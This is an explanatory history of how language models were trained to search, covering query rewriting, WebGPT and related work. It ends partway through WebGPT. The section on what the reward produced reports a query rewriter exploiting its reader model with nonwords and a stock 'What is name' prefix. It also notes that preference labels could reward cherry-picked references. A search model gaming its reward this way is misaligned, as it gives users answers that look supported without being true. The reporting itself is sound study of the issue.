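# How language models were trained to search the web, from query rewriting to WebGPT, GopherCite and reasoning agents

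## What it takes to train a model to search

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. What it can recall is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it lacks information published after its training and is unreliable on obscure facts. Access to a search engine helps with both problems if the model uses it well. A *search agent* is a language model that decides what to search for, what to read and when to answer.

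Training a model to search requires a *training signal*, information that marks one behavior as better than another. Researchers have changed that signal several times. Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for the relevant documents its rewritten queries retrieved. At OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used recordings of people browsing the web, and then people's choices between pairs of answers. At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had raters judge each answer together with the quotation offered as evidence. Since 2025, many groups, including Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *Search-R1*, have rewarded only a correct final answer.

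### One question, three searches

Jin and colleagues show their trained model working on a question that asks in which city and state the singer who launched the perfume Curious was born. This is a *multi-hop question*, which requires combining facts from several documents. One document links the perfume to a singer, and another gives the singer's birthplace. A comparison model, which the group had trained to reason without a search engine, wrongly attributed the perfume to Beyoncé and answered Houston.

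The model with search first searched for "Curious fragrance information" and received a passage about the perfume, which names Britney Spears. It then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and received a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. That was enough to answer, but the model also searched for "McComb, Mississippi location" and received a passage about the town before answering correctly. In this system, the engine returns passages directly to the model. In a browser like WebGPT's, the model first sees a page of links and needs a further action to open the article on the perfume, and perhaps another to scroll to the right line.

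A *trajectory* is the full record of such an attempt, including its queries, pages read, reasoning and final answer. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\tau = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, r)$, where each $a$ is an action such as a query or a request to open a page, each $o$ is what the action returned, and $r$ is the final answer. The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The *environment* is everything that responds to the policy's actions, here the search engine and the documents it searches. Nogueira and Cho treated the engine as a black box, so the policy learns to use it by sending text and receiving results, without access to its workings.

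### Why ordinary supervised learning falls short

In supervised learning, every input comes with its correct output. The training program computes a gradient, which gives for each parameter how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly, and then shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. The perfume question has a correct output, but the model has to search before producing it. To trace a wrong answer back to a bad first query, the program would have to differentiate through the search engine, and a query is a string of words. If a parameter moves slightly, the model either writes the same query and gets identical results, or writes a different one and the results change abruptly, so there is no gradient to show how to improve the query.

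Some systems avoid this problem by replacing the search engine. They convert questions and passages into lists of numbers and select the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Because similarity varies smoothly, gradients can pass through it. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes optimization fast, but it doesn't work with an ordinary search engine, and they wanted to use Bing because it was already powerful and its index was up to date.

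Supplying a correct action for every step is also difficult, because there is rarely only one correct sequence of queries. "Curious perfume singer" would probably have led to Spears as well, and so might "Curious Elizabeth Arden", after the company that sells the perfume. If only one of these queries is labeled as correct, the others count as mistakes. Nogueira and Cho had a similar problem on a smaller scale when they built a supervised model for comparison. They had to label each candidate query word as useful or not according to whether adding that word alone improved the results. This assumes that words contribute independently, but a word like "birthplace" is mostly useful alongside a name.

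A model can also learn from *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of a person or another model doing the task. Supervised training on these examples is called *behavior cloning*. At each step, the model receives what the demonstrator saw, and training raises the probability of the action the demonstrator took. This works well for teaching the format of browser commands to a model that has never used a browser. But the model also learns to copy the demonstrator's detours, and the training doesn't depend on whether the resulting answer was good. Nakano and colleagues thought demonstrations alone were unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance.

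### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning does without correct steps. The policy attempts the task, something scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that higher-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Most of the systems in this history do this with a *policy gradient*, a family of methods that goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In its general form:

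$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J$ for the average reward the policy receives, and $R$ for the reward for one trajectory. The baseline $b$ is commonly an estimate of the average reward. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$, given everything it had seen up to then. Moving the parameters along the gradient of this probability's logarithm makes that action more likely. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many trajectories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as supervised learning in which the labels are the model's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out.

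The method suits this problem because its formula has no term for the search engine. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability of responding as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and they drop out, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows. Running the policy and recording the rewards is enough to compute the rest.

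Suppose the policy has only two possible first queries for the perfume question. The specific one, "Curious fragrance", always leads to the right answer and earns a reward of 1. The vague one, "singer fragrance birthplace", never does and earns 0. The policy currently picks the specific query 25% of the time, so the average reward is 0.25, which serves as the baseline. The model keeps an adjustable score for each query and converts the two scores into probabilities with the softmax function. When the policy picks the specific query, the gradient of that query's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, or 0.75. When the policy picks the vague query, the gradient of the vague query's log-probability with respect to the specific query's score is $-0.25$.

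Suppose the step size is 1, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice. If the policy tries the specific query and succeeds, that query's score rises by $(1 - 0.25) \times 0.75 = 0.5625$. If it tries the vague query and fails, the specific query's score still rises, but only by $(0 - 0.25) \times (-0.25) = 0.0625$. In each case the vague query's score falls by the same amount. The success would lift the probability of the specific query from 25% to about 51%, and the failure would lift it to about 27%.

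Without the baseline, the two updates become 0.75 and 0. Their average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.1875 either way, so the baseline does not change the average update. It does make individual updates less erratic, cutting their variance in this example by more than half, from about 0.105 to 0.047. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the general result for a suitable baseline that does not depend on the action taken. A side effect that matters later in this history is that when every attempt at a question succeeds, or every attempt fails, the reward equals the baseline and the model learns nothing from that question.

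### One verdict for many actions

The example had a single action, but a real trajectory has many, and the formula applies the same $R - b$ to each. When the attempt at the perfume question succeeds, the update makes all three searches more likely, including the redundant third one. Jin and colleagues interpret that third search as the model verifying its conclusion. But the model may not have recognized that it already had the answer, because just before the search it wrote that it still needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" was. A reward for the correct answer is the same in either case.

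When the result is known only at the end, it is hard to tell which actions were responsible for it. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, and notes that in a failed attempt, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Xu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese search company Baidu, measured this mismatch in their own search agents. In attempts that ended in a correct answer, 83.5% of the steps produced none of the evidence on the researchers' list. In failed attempts, 7.0% of the steps did produce some. The first figure probably overstates the waste, since a search that rules out a wrong candidate counts as producing nothing and the list did not cover every valid route to an answer.

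Training works despite this because the effects of useless searches average out over many attempts. A useless search appears in failed attempts about as often as in successful ones, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel. Longer trajectories require more attempts.

### The available signals

The formula does not specify where the reward $R$ comes from. The table lists the main possible sources, along with demonstrations, which give the model actions to copy and need no reward.

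| Training signal | What it costs to obtain | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Documents retrieved | A list of relevant documents for each question | Whether the model draws the right answer from them |
| Answer matched to a reference | One short, settled answer per question | How the model reached the answer; correct answers in other words |
| Human demonstrations | About 15 minutes each for Nakano and colleagues | Whether a different route would have given a better answer |
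| Human preferences | About 10 minutes per comparison for Nakano and colleagues | Whether a well-supported answer is true |
| Rubric grades | Written criteria, plus a grader's work on every answer | Anything the criteria omit |
| Step-level rewards | A judgment on each action, often from a separately trained model | How the action fits into the whole attempt |

Lists of relevant documents can be made without human labeling. One dataset that Nogueira and Cho used takes its queries from Wikipedia headings, such as "Sea Turtle, Diet", and counts the paragraphs under each heading as the relevant documents. They rewarded the model for recall, the share of the relevant documents that appear in the results. On the perfume question, a model that found both passages would earn full recall even if it then answered "Houston".

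Matching answers to a reference closes that gap but creates other problems. The strictest score is *exact match*, which requires text identical to the reference, usually after minor changes to case and punctuation. A model that answered "McComb" without the state would score zero on exact match but about 0.67 on *F1*, which measures word overlap. Exact match can also reject a correct answer. One of the failures that Jin and colleagues print is a question about the title of Weezer's debut album. The model answered "Weezer", which is the album's actual title, but the reference was its nickname, "The Blue Album".

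A more serious gap is that a correct answer need not come from searching. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that the document collection lacked the necessary evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. A model trained with Search-R1's method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. For 831 of them, every attempt was correct, so the reward equaled the baseline and training on them did no harm. Training on the other 866, close to a tenth of the training set, adjusted the model's search behavior based on answers that may have had little to do with searching.

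Human judgment can cover questions that have no short answer, but collecting it takes many hours. Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, which took roughly 1,550 and 3,600 hours at their reported averages. Two labelers comparing the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time. The comparisons are used to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and its predictions supply the reward. To keep the task manageable, the labelers judged whether the sources supported an answer and did no independent research into whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues warned that this can reward a model for cherry-picking convincing references, and Menick and colleagues also stressed that a claim can be supported by evidence and still be false. This could easily happen with the perfume question. Kentwood, Louisiana, is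 well known as Spears's hometown, and a rater shown a quotation saying so might well accept "Kentwood, Louisiana" as a supported answer.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring an open-ended answer. The grader is usually another model, so using a rubric moves much of this work from people to machines. A person or a model still has to write criteria that fit the question, and the policy being trained has no incentive to do well on qualities the list omits.

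Step-level rewards address credit assignment directly by scoring single actions, such as one search query, but they need a judge for every step. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes one system that trains a dedicated model as the judge and another that scores each query for novelty and usefulness. Simpler measures, such as the amount of new information a search returns, take less computation, but according to *ARBOR* (2026) they miss qualitative aspects of search strategy. A step can also be hard to judge when it happens. The first search in the perfume trajectory returned nothing about anyone's birthplace, so a judge looking for the answer in the results would give it no credit, although the second search depended on it. *PiCA* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that score each turn in isolation. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) deals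 with the delay by waiting until the model states a fact it has found, then passing a fixed share of the reward back to the search that found it.

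## 2016 to 2021: Rewriting queries with reinforcement learning

A conventional search engine matches the words in a query to the words in documents. Lucene, an open-source engine common in research, ranks documents with a formula called BM25. A document scores higher the more often it contains the query's words, and rare words count for more. A relevant document that uses different words can score zero. Since the early 1970s, researchers had eased this problem with relevance feedback, which adds words from promising results to the query. The automatic version treats the top results as relevant. Nogueira and Cho kept this procedure but used a neural network, trained with reinforcement learning, to choose the words.

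### Choosing words for a better query

Their system first sends the original query to Lucene. It then pools the query's words with the first 300 words of each of the top seven Wikipedia articles returned, and the network selects words for the new query from these candidates. In the best version, a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time while updating an internal state, condenses the query into a vector (a list of numbers). The system also produces a vector for each candidate word together with its neighbors. A final layer combines the two vectors into a probability that the word belongs in the new query.

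During training, the system includes or omits each word at random according to its probability, so it tries different combinations for the same query. Lucene runs the new query, and the reward is recall in the top 40 results. A second, small network predicts the expected reward for each query, which serves as the baseline in the policy gradient. After training, the system instead keeps every word whose probability exceeds a threshold. One version turned "Daikon Cultivation" into "Daikon Cultivation root seed grow fast-growing Chinese leaves". The top three results then included a paragraph on Chinese and Indian varieties that was not in the top three for the original query.

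Nogueira and Cho tested the system on three tasks. TREC-CAR is the dataset built from Wikipedia headings. In the Jeopardy task, the query is a clue from the American quiz show and the only relevant document is the Wikipedia article whose title is the answer. In the citation task, the query is the title of an academic paper and the relevant documents are the papers it cites. The table gives percentage recall in the top 40 results.

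| Method | TREC-CAR | Jeopardy | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Best automatic feedback, no trained network | 45.1 | 30.5 | 13.2 |
| Supervised word selection | 45.3 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 33.7 | 15.1 |
| Estimated ceiling (RL oracle) | 55.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 |

To estimate how much improvement was possible, they split the test queries into small groups, of 100 for instance, and trained a separate model on each group until it stopped improving. Each model was scored on the same queries it trained on, so the result shows what good word choices could achieve, although better ones may exist. By this measure, reinforcement learning achieved about a third of the possible improvement on TREC-CAR, just over half on Jeopardy and a fifth on citations.

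On Jeopardy, ordinary feedback without reinforcement learning accounted for 7.1 of the 10.3 points gained over the original query. Differences in architecture also affect the comparison with supervised learning, because the best supervised model used a convolutional network, which looks at short windows of text, while the best reinforcement learning model used a recurrent one. When both used convolutional networks, reinforcement learning was ahead by 2.0 points on TREC-CAR, 2.3 on Jeopardy and 0.9 on citations. With a simpler network that did not look at neighboring words, it had no advantage on TREC-CAR.

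Reinforcement learning's remaining advantage probably comes from judging words together, since the supervised model learned from labels assigned to each word separately. A perfect selector using those labels would have scored only 50.8 on TREC-CAR, 5.1 points below the upper limit for reinforcement learning.

Recall carries no penalty for useless words, so the rewrites included common ones like "the", and the best model's queries averaged 47 words. A variant that picked words in sequence and decided when to stop cut the average to 15 words and lost at most half a point of recall on each task. The system could also rewrite the query a second time using the new results, but this brought no significant improvement.

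The reward was also slow to compute, because every attempt required a search. The best model took 8 to 10 days to train on one graphics processor. Partly for this reason, Wang, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) dropped recall from the reward in *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval*. They instead used predictions of how well a query would perform, which require only statistics about the document collection. They also tried to run the 2017 system, but its code no longer worked on modern hardware.

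### Rewarding the answer

In *Ask the Right Questions* (2017), Buck, Bulian and colleagues at Google based the reward on the answer instead, to optimize the final measure of performance directly. Their approach, Active Question Answering, places a model between the user and a question-answering program. The model rewrites the user's question in many ways, collects an answer to each version and returns one of them. Search agents returned to answer-based rewards in 2025.

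The question-answering program was BiDAF, a neural network that reads a passage and marks the stretch of text most likely to answer a question. Buck and colleagues trained it on SearchQA, a set of more than 140,000 *Jeopardy!* clues, each with snippets of text from Google's top results. They then froze it and trained only the rewriting model. BiDAF read the top ten snippets that came with the original clue, and for about 10% of the clues those snippets did not contain the answer. A rewrite could change how BiDAF read the snippets but could not bring in new ones. In this respect the system was further from web search than the 2017 word selector, which changed what the search engine returned.

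Writing a whole question is harder than picking words from a list, and there were few English paraphrases to learn from. Buck and colleagues therefore trained a translation model on United Nations documents in six languages, using 340 million examples that covered every pairing of two different languages. They then had it translate from English into English. The results were poor. Given "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?", the model produced "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" After further training on about 1.5 million pairs of similar questions, it produced "What year did superbowl take place?"

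Reinforcement learning started from that paraphraser. For each clue, the model sampled rewrites and sent them to BiDAF. The reward was the F1 overlap between BiDAF's answer and the reference answer to the original clue, and the baseline was the average reward of the model's rewrites of the same clue. Training ran for 100,000 updates of 64 examples each.

At test time the system has no reference answer, so it needs another way to choose among the answers it collects. Buck and colleagues generated 20 rewrites of every training question and trained a separate network, the selector, to predict whether each answer was better or worse than the average for that question. The selector also learned from answer scores, but by supervised learning. The table gives F1 on the test set.

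| Source of questions | One question | 20 questions and a selector |
|---|---|---|
| Original clue | 34.6 | – |
| Short extracts from the clue | 29.0 | 42.8 |
| Paraphraser before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Paraphraser after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

The complete system scored 11.0 points higher than the original clue alone. The paraphraser without reinforcement learning, given its own selector, gained 8.3 points, so about three quarters of the improvement came from asking many versions of a question and choosing well among the answers. Reinforcement learning added the other 2.7. The paraphraser itself contributed little, since extracts of three to six words, chosen by statistics on which words occur together, did about as well. The trained selector did matter, because taking the answer with BiDAF's highest confidence score gave only 40.2.

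Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on single rewrites, which rose by 5.8 points. But the paraphraser had initially made the questions worse, and 3.6 of those points only reversed that loss. With a perfect selector, all the sources of rewrites would have reached an F1 of about 58, which suggests that reinforcement learning made good answers more frequent among the 20 but added few new ones.

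### What the reward produced

SearchQA strips its clues down to keywords. One about Tolstoy reads "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". The paraphraser turned this into "Who influenced count wrote war?", which is close to a question. After reinforcement learning, the best rewrite was "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

Buck and colleagues found that 99.8% of the best rewrites began with "What is name". The phrase never occurs in the original clues, and only nine of the paraphraser's rewrites began with it. The researchers speculated that it helped because nearly all the answers are names. The best rewrites also repeated words more than the clues did and often included several forms of one word. Both changes make the question more likely to match something in the snippets. Older search systems achieve a similar effect by giving important words more weight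 and reducing words to their stems.

Other changes exploited the way BiDAF was built. The rewriting model sometimes changed "dense" to "densey", which is not a word. BiDAF reads words partly as sequences of characters, so it could still use the resemblance to "dense". In another case, the clue asked for the state where the Cleveland Peninsula lies, and BiDAF answered with an extract of more than 100 words and symbols that began with "alaska", for an F1 of 0.02. A rewrite that contained "state" four times shortened the answer to "alaska" alone and raised the F1 to 1.

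Nothing in the reward favored readable English. In a separate paraphrasing test, which used captions that different people had written for the same image, the model's BLEU-based score fell from 11.4 to 8.6 after reinforcement learning. BLEU counts the words and phrases that the model's output shares with the human versions. Buck and colleagues compared this change to that in other researchers' negotiation chatbots, whose language also drifted from English when the reward did not depend on fluency.

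Training could also fail completely. The model sometimes collapsed into producing the same meaningless rewrite for every question. This still earned some reward, because BiDAF has strong expectations about which parts of a snippet look like an answer and can guess right with hardly any help from the question. Once the policy puts nearly all its probability on one rewrite, it stops trying others and cannot discover that they are better. To counter this, Buck and colleagues added a bonus for staying uncertain:

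$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[R - B\big] + \lambda H, \qquad H = -\sum_{t}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\log p_t(w)$$

Here $R$ is the F1 reward, $B$ is the baseline and $p_t(w)$ is the probability that the policy gives to word $w$ at position $t$. The entropy $H$ is zero when the policy is certain of every word and highest when it gives all words equal probability. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001. The model chose from about 16,000 words and word fragments, so a random choice has an entropy of about 9.7 and adds roughly 0.01 to the objective at each position. That is small next to the difference between a right and a wrong answer, but it can keep the policy trying different rewrites when several earn similar rewards. Too large a weight produces random questions. Nogueira and Cho had added a similar term in 2017, after their word probabilities became so extreme that the model stopped exploring. In Buck and colleagues'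 system the term usually prevented full collapse, but the policy still collapsed partially, with "What is name" appearing in nearly all its questions.

### A stronger reader removes the benefit

If much of the benefit came from having many different rewrites, researchers could train for variety directly. In *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018) trained ten rewriters, each on a different random tenth of the data, and an aggregator to choose among the results. With BiDAF as the reader, this raised F1 on SearchQA from 45.6 to 49.0, and training took one day instead of ten.

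The same approach worked for finding documents, and Nogueira and colleagues measured the effects of its two parts separately. They used mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the list. On the Jeopardy development set, a single rewriter scored 15.0. Reordering its results with the aggregator gave 21.2, and sampling 20 rewrites from the same rewriter gave 21.5. Ten separately trained rewriters reached 29.7. Additional samples from one rewriter were evidently too similar to help much.

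They then replaced BiDAF with BERT, a stronger network that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text. BERT alone scored 69.1 on SearchQA, twice BiDAF's score on the original clues. Adding ten rewriters and the aggregator left the score at 69.1. A perfect aggregator would have reached 75.4, so better answers were available. Nogueira and colleagues suspected that the rewrites and answers held too little information for the aggregator to recognize the good ones. Another likely reason is that many of the earlier rewrites had compensated for weaknesses that BERT had to a lesser degree than BiDAF.

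BERT had a similar effect on document search. On TREC-CAR, the ten rewriters scored 14.3 in mean average precision with the original aggregator and 36.4 with BERT as the aggregator. A conventional feedback method with no neural network scored 35.5 when BERT reordered its results. Better ranking of the results therefore added more than 20 points, compared with about one point from learned rewriting.

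### From single rewrites to sequences of actions

All these systems rewrote a question and then received a result, so they couldn't follow a lead. Nogueira and Cho had worked on longer sequences of actions before they turned to queries. In *End-to-End Goal-Driven Web Navigation* (2016), their model navigates Wikipedia by following links. It starts on a page that lists the main topics and receives one, two or four sentences from an unknown article. At each page it can follow a link or stop, and it succeeds if it stops on a page that contains the sentences. It can look at a linked page's text before choosing the link, but it can explore at most four links per page.

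They defined a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure but used it only to measure performance, and trained the model by behavior cloning. Their software walked at random from the starting page, took sentences from the page where it ended up, and kept the route as a demonstration. This produced up to 12 million training examples without human demonstrators, though each showed only one of many possible routes.

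Given four sentences, the best model reached a correct page in 46.8% of trials when the target was two links away, 34.2% at four links and 28.2% at eight. Five volunteers succeeded in 14.5%, 8.8% and 5.0% of trials. The volunteers had no training on the task and tired quickly from reading so many articles, so Nogueira and Cho advised against using it to compare machines with people. On *Jeopardy!* clues, the model's first choice was the right article 18.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for Google restricted to Wikipedia and 6.3% for Lucene. Without the earlier training on sentences from articles, the model scored 13.9%.

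Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Machine Comprehension with Information Seeking Agents*, objected that a model trained to copy only some of the valid routes may do poorly on new questions. They instead used reinforcement learning, on a smaller scale, to train a model to answer questions about a single document. The model starts with only the document's opening sentence. In at most 20 steps, it can move to the next or previous sentence, jump to the next occurrence of a word with a Ctrl+F command, or stop and answer. A harder version removes the next and previous commands.

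The model was rewarded for stopping when the answer was somewhere in the text it could still see. A separate part of the network was trained by supervised learning to mark the answer, using the cases in which the model had stopped in the right place. This separated the task of finding the evidence, which has no single correct sequence of actions, from the task of reading it, where the correct output is known.

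Yuan and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning methods. A2C is a policy gradient method with a learned baseline. DQN estimates the total future reward of each possible action and favors the highest, but is made to try others some of the time. They built their test documents from the existing datasets SQuAD, whose paragraphs have about five sentences, and NewsQA, whose articles have about thirty. The table shows the best F1 score, from 0 to 1, for each combination.

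| Documents | Commands | DQN | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD paragraphs | All four | 0.666 | 0.484 |
| SQuAD paragraphs | Ctrl+F and stop only | 0.551 | 0.163 |
| NewsQA articles | All four | 0.360 | 0.333 |
| NewsQA articles | Ctrl+F and stop only | 0.367 | 0.167 |

The model that scored 0.666 kept the last five sentences in memory, which is nearly a whole SQuAD paragraph, so its score makes the task look easier than it was. A model that remembered only one sentence scored at most 0.583.

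Finding the evidence was the harder part. In the best run on NewsQA, F1 was 0.367 overall but 0.632 when the answer was in view as the model stopped. Having many possible search words made the search much harder, because random attempts rarely hit on a useful one. On SQuAD with only Ctrl+F and stop, DQN reached 0.551 when it had to take the search word from the question, but at most 0.264 when it could use any of the dataset's 109,689 words. Yuan and colleagues suspected that A2C did worse on new documents because nothing in it guaranteed that the policy would keep trying different actions. They suggested adding a command to click on links, so that a model could move through the web to answer harder questions.

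### Retrieval that gradients can pass through

In 2020, several groups avoided trial and error by replacing the search engine with a comparison of vectors. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) used pairs of questions and passages to train one network to produce vectors for questions and another to produce vectors for passages. Their system, DPR, ranked a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for more questions than Lucene with BM25 did, by 9 to 19 percentage points. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes results in which DPR beat BM25 on four of five datasets and combining the two usually worked better still.

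DPR needs examples of good passages. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained the retriever without them. Their model hides words in ordinary text, retrieves documents and tries to predict what is missing. It computes the probability of the correct words $y$ given the text $x$ by averaging over the documents $z$ it might retrieve:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

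The second factor, the probability of retrieving each document, comes from comparing the vectors. Guu and colleagues show that the gradient changes the relevance score of each document in proportion to

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

This is positive when the document makes the correct words more likely than an average retrieval would. Suppose the model is equally likely to retrieve two documents, and the probability of predicting the right word is 0.8 with one and 0.2 with the other. The average is 0.5, so the first document's $r$ is $(1.6 - 1) \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and the other's is $-0.3$. The policy gradient also compares each action's result with an average, but an action has to be sampled before its result can be measured. REALM's gradient covers all the retrieved documents at once.

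The drawback is that the system must maintain its own search index. Every update to the document network makes the stored vectors slightly out of date, so Guu and colleagues recomputed all of them every few hundred training steps. According to *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), this quickly becomes impractical for a collection of trillions of words and word fragments. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues avoided recomputing the vectors in their system, RAG. They started from DPR, kept its document vectors fixed, and trained only the question network and the model that writes the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, RAG matched the reference answer exactly for 44.5% of questions. DPR with a separate reader scored 41.5%, REALM 40.4%, and a much larger model that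 answered from memory 34.5%. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) follows this line of work to RETRO and Atlas, which used retrieval with larger collections and more general models.

These systems retrieve documents for their input but are not trained to read the results and search again. They also cannot learn to use an outside search engine such as Bing.

### Imitating synthetic searches

In *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents*, Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues (2021) returned to an ordinary search engine and trained models to refine a query over as many as 20 steps. At each step, the model sees the best results so far and adds something to the query. It can add a plain word, require or exclude a word, or give a word more or less weight, and it can apply a requirement to the title or the text. They compared behavior cloning with reinforcement learning. They had no recordings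 of expert searchers to clone, so they generated synthetic ones.

Their procedure adds the known answer to the question, searches among documents that contain the answer, and lists the words that appear in the results. It then starts again from the original question and tries refinements that require or emphasize words from that list, or exclude words missing from it. At each step it may use only words that a model in the same position could see. It tests up to 100 refinements of each type, keeps the one that most improves the results, and repeats until no refinement improves them.

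For the question "who won season 2 great british baking show", the engine first returned pages about the American version of the show. The procedure gave more weight to "final", then required "bake" in the title, and then "2". These changes led to the second series of *The Great British Bake Off* and its winner, Joanne Wheatley. With all the operators available, the procedure produced 298,654 steps from 77,492 questions. On the development set, it averaged about five steps per question.

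Adolphs and colleagues compared search results using a score $S$ between 0 and 1 that combines three measures. The first, with a weight of 0.2, rewards documents that contain the answer and appear near the top. The second, with a weight of 0.6, rewards documents from which a BERT reader extracts exactly the right answer. The third, with a weight of 0.2, is a BERT model's estimate of the probability that the documents contain an answer. The researchers combined the measures because a model that explores freely may find ways to exploit any single one. In the baking example, the score rose from 0.040 to 0.552.

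For reinforcement learning, the reward at each step was the change in that score:

$$r_t = S_t - S_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = S_T - S_0$$

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the rewards for a session add up to its total improvement, while each query still gets immediate credit for its own contribution. This is an early step-level reward, a kind that researchers returned to for search agents in 2025 and 2026.

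The cloned model was T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning model used MuZero, an algorithm for games that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. This model had 110 million parameters and trained for about ten days. Adolphs and colleagues had to restrict which actions and words it could consider at each point. Early in training, they also gave it hints about useful words in up to half of the sessions. The table gives results on Natural Questions, in percent.

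| Method | Answer in top result | Answer in top 5 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 28.7 | 53.8 | 28.5 |
| One BM25 search, results reordered by BERT | 44.9 | 53.8 | 41.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (MuZero) | 48.0 | 60.0 | 32.6 |
| Behavior cloning (T5) | 52.6 | 66.6 | 44.0 |
| DPR | 52.5 | 72.2 | 41.5 |
| Synthetic sessions, with the answer known | 73.7 | 88.2 | 62.4 |

Cloning scored highest on every measure, and it matched DPR on the top result while using a traditional search engine. MuZero found more documents containing the answer than a single search did, but its exact match score was 8.5 points below a single search with reordered results. Adolphs and colleagues note that the reader was less accurate on the agents' results because it had trained only on results from plain BM25 searches, while the agents brought up documents from much further down the ranking.

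The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal, because T5 had a hundred times as many parameters, had more pretraining, and learned from sessions that a program had selected with knowledge of the answers. Adolphs and colleagues attributed its advantage to all of these. But the reinforcement learning model also seems to have had a weakness of its own, since it settled on a single type of action, doubling the weight of a word, and never found a better mix. The cloned models had difficulty switching between actions too, and the best one had learned only from sessions that changed the weights of words. A version trained with the full set of actions once required its results to contain the misspelled word "highschool", which excluded every good document. The model had no way to undo the step.

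T5 still performed far worse than the synthetic sessions it was trained to copy. It learned only from finished sessions, so it never practiced recovering from its own mistakes, which Adolphs and colleagues saw as a reason to return to reinforcement learning. They also noted that, unlike people, their models mostly filtered and reordered results and could not generalize or rephrase a query. It was unclear where training data for those skills would come from. For future work, they proposed learning from how people search, and cited WebGPT.

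## 2021: WebGPT learns from demonstrations and preferences

Adolphs and colleagues had to generate their expert searches with a program, whereas OpenAI used searches done by people to train WebGPT, which it published in December 2021. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, that was trained further to use a text-only web browser. Nakano and colleagues worked with versions of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They relied on Bing to retrieve documents and focused on teaching the model to answer questions using a search engine, a skill that people already have and a language model can imitate.

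### A browser made of text

At every step, the model receives a written summary of its current state and replies with one command. Nakano and colleagues print one such summary, from a session on how to train the neighborhood crows to bring gifts. It contains the question, a passage already quoted from a bird-watching blog, and the four actions so far (a search, a click, a quotation and a return to the search results). It then gives the current page's title, the scroll bar's position, the visible text and the number of actions left (96).

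| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click, with a link's number | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| Scroll up or down, by 1 to 3 | Moves the visible part of the page |
| Top; Back | Returns to the top of the page; to the previous page |
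| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops without answering |

Any other output has no effect but still uses up an action. The commands resemble those Yuan and colleagues gave their single-document reader, plus the clickable links they had suggested adding.

The summary is the model's only memory. A fact the model read ten steps ago is lost unless the model quoted it, so quoting serves as note-taking as well as citation. Browsing stops when the model issues an end command or reaches its limit on actions or on the total length of its quotations. If it has saved at least one quotation, it then receives the question and the numbered quotations, each with the title and domain of its page, and writes the answer from these alone.

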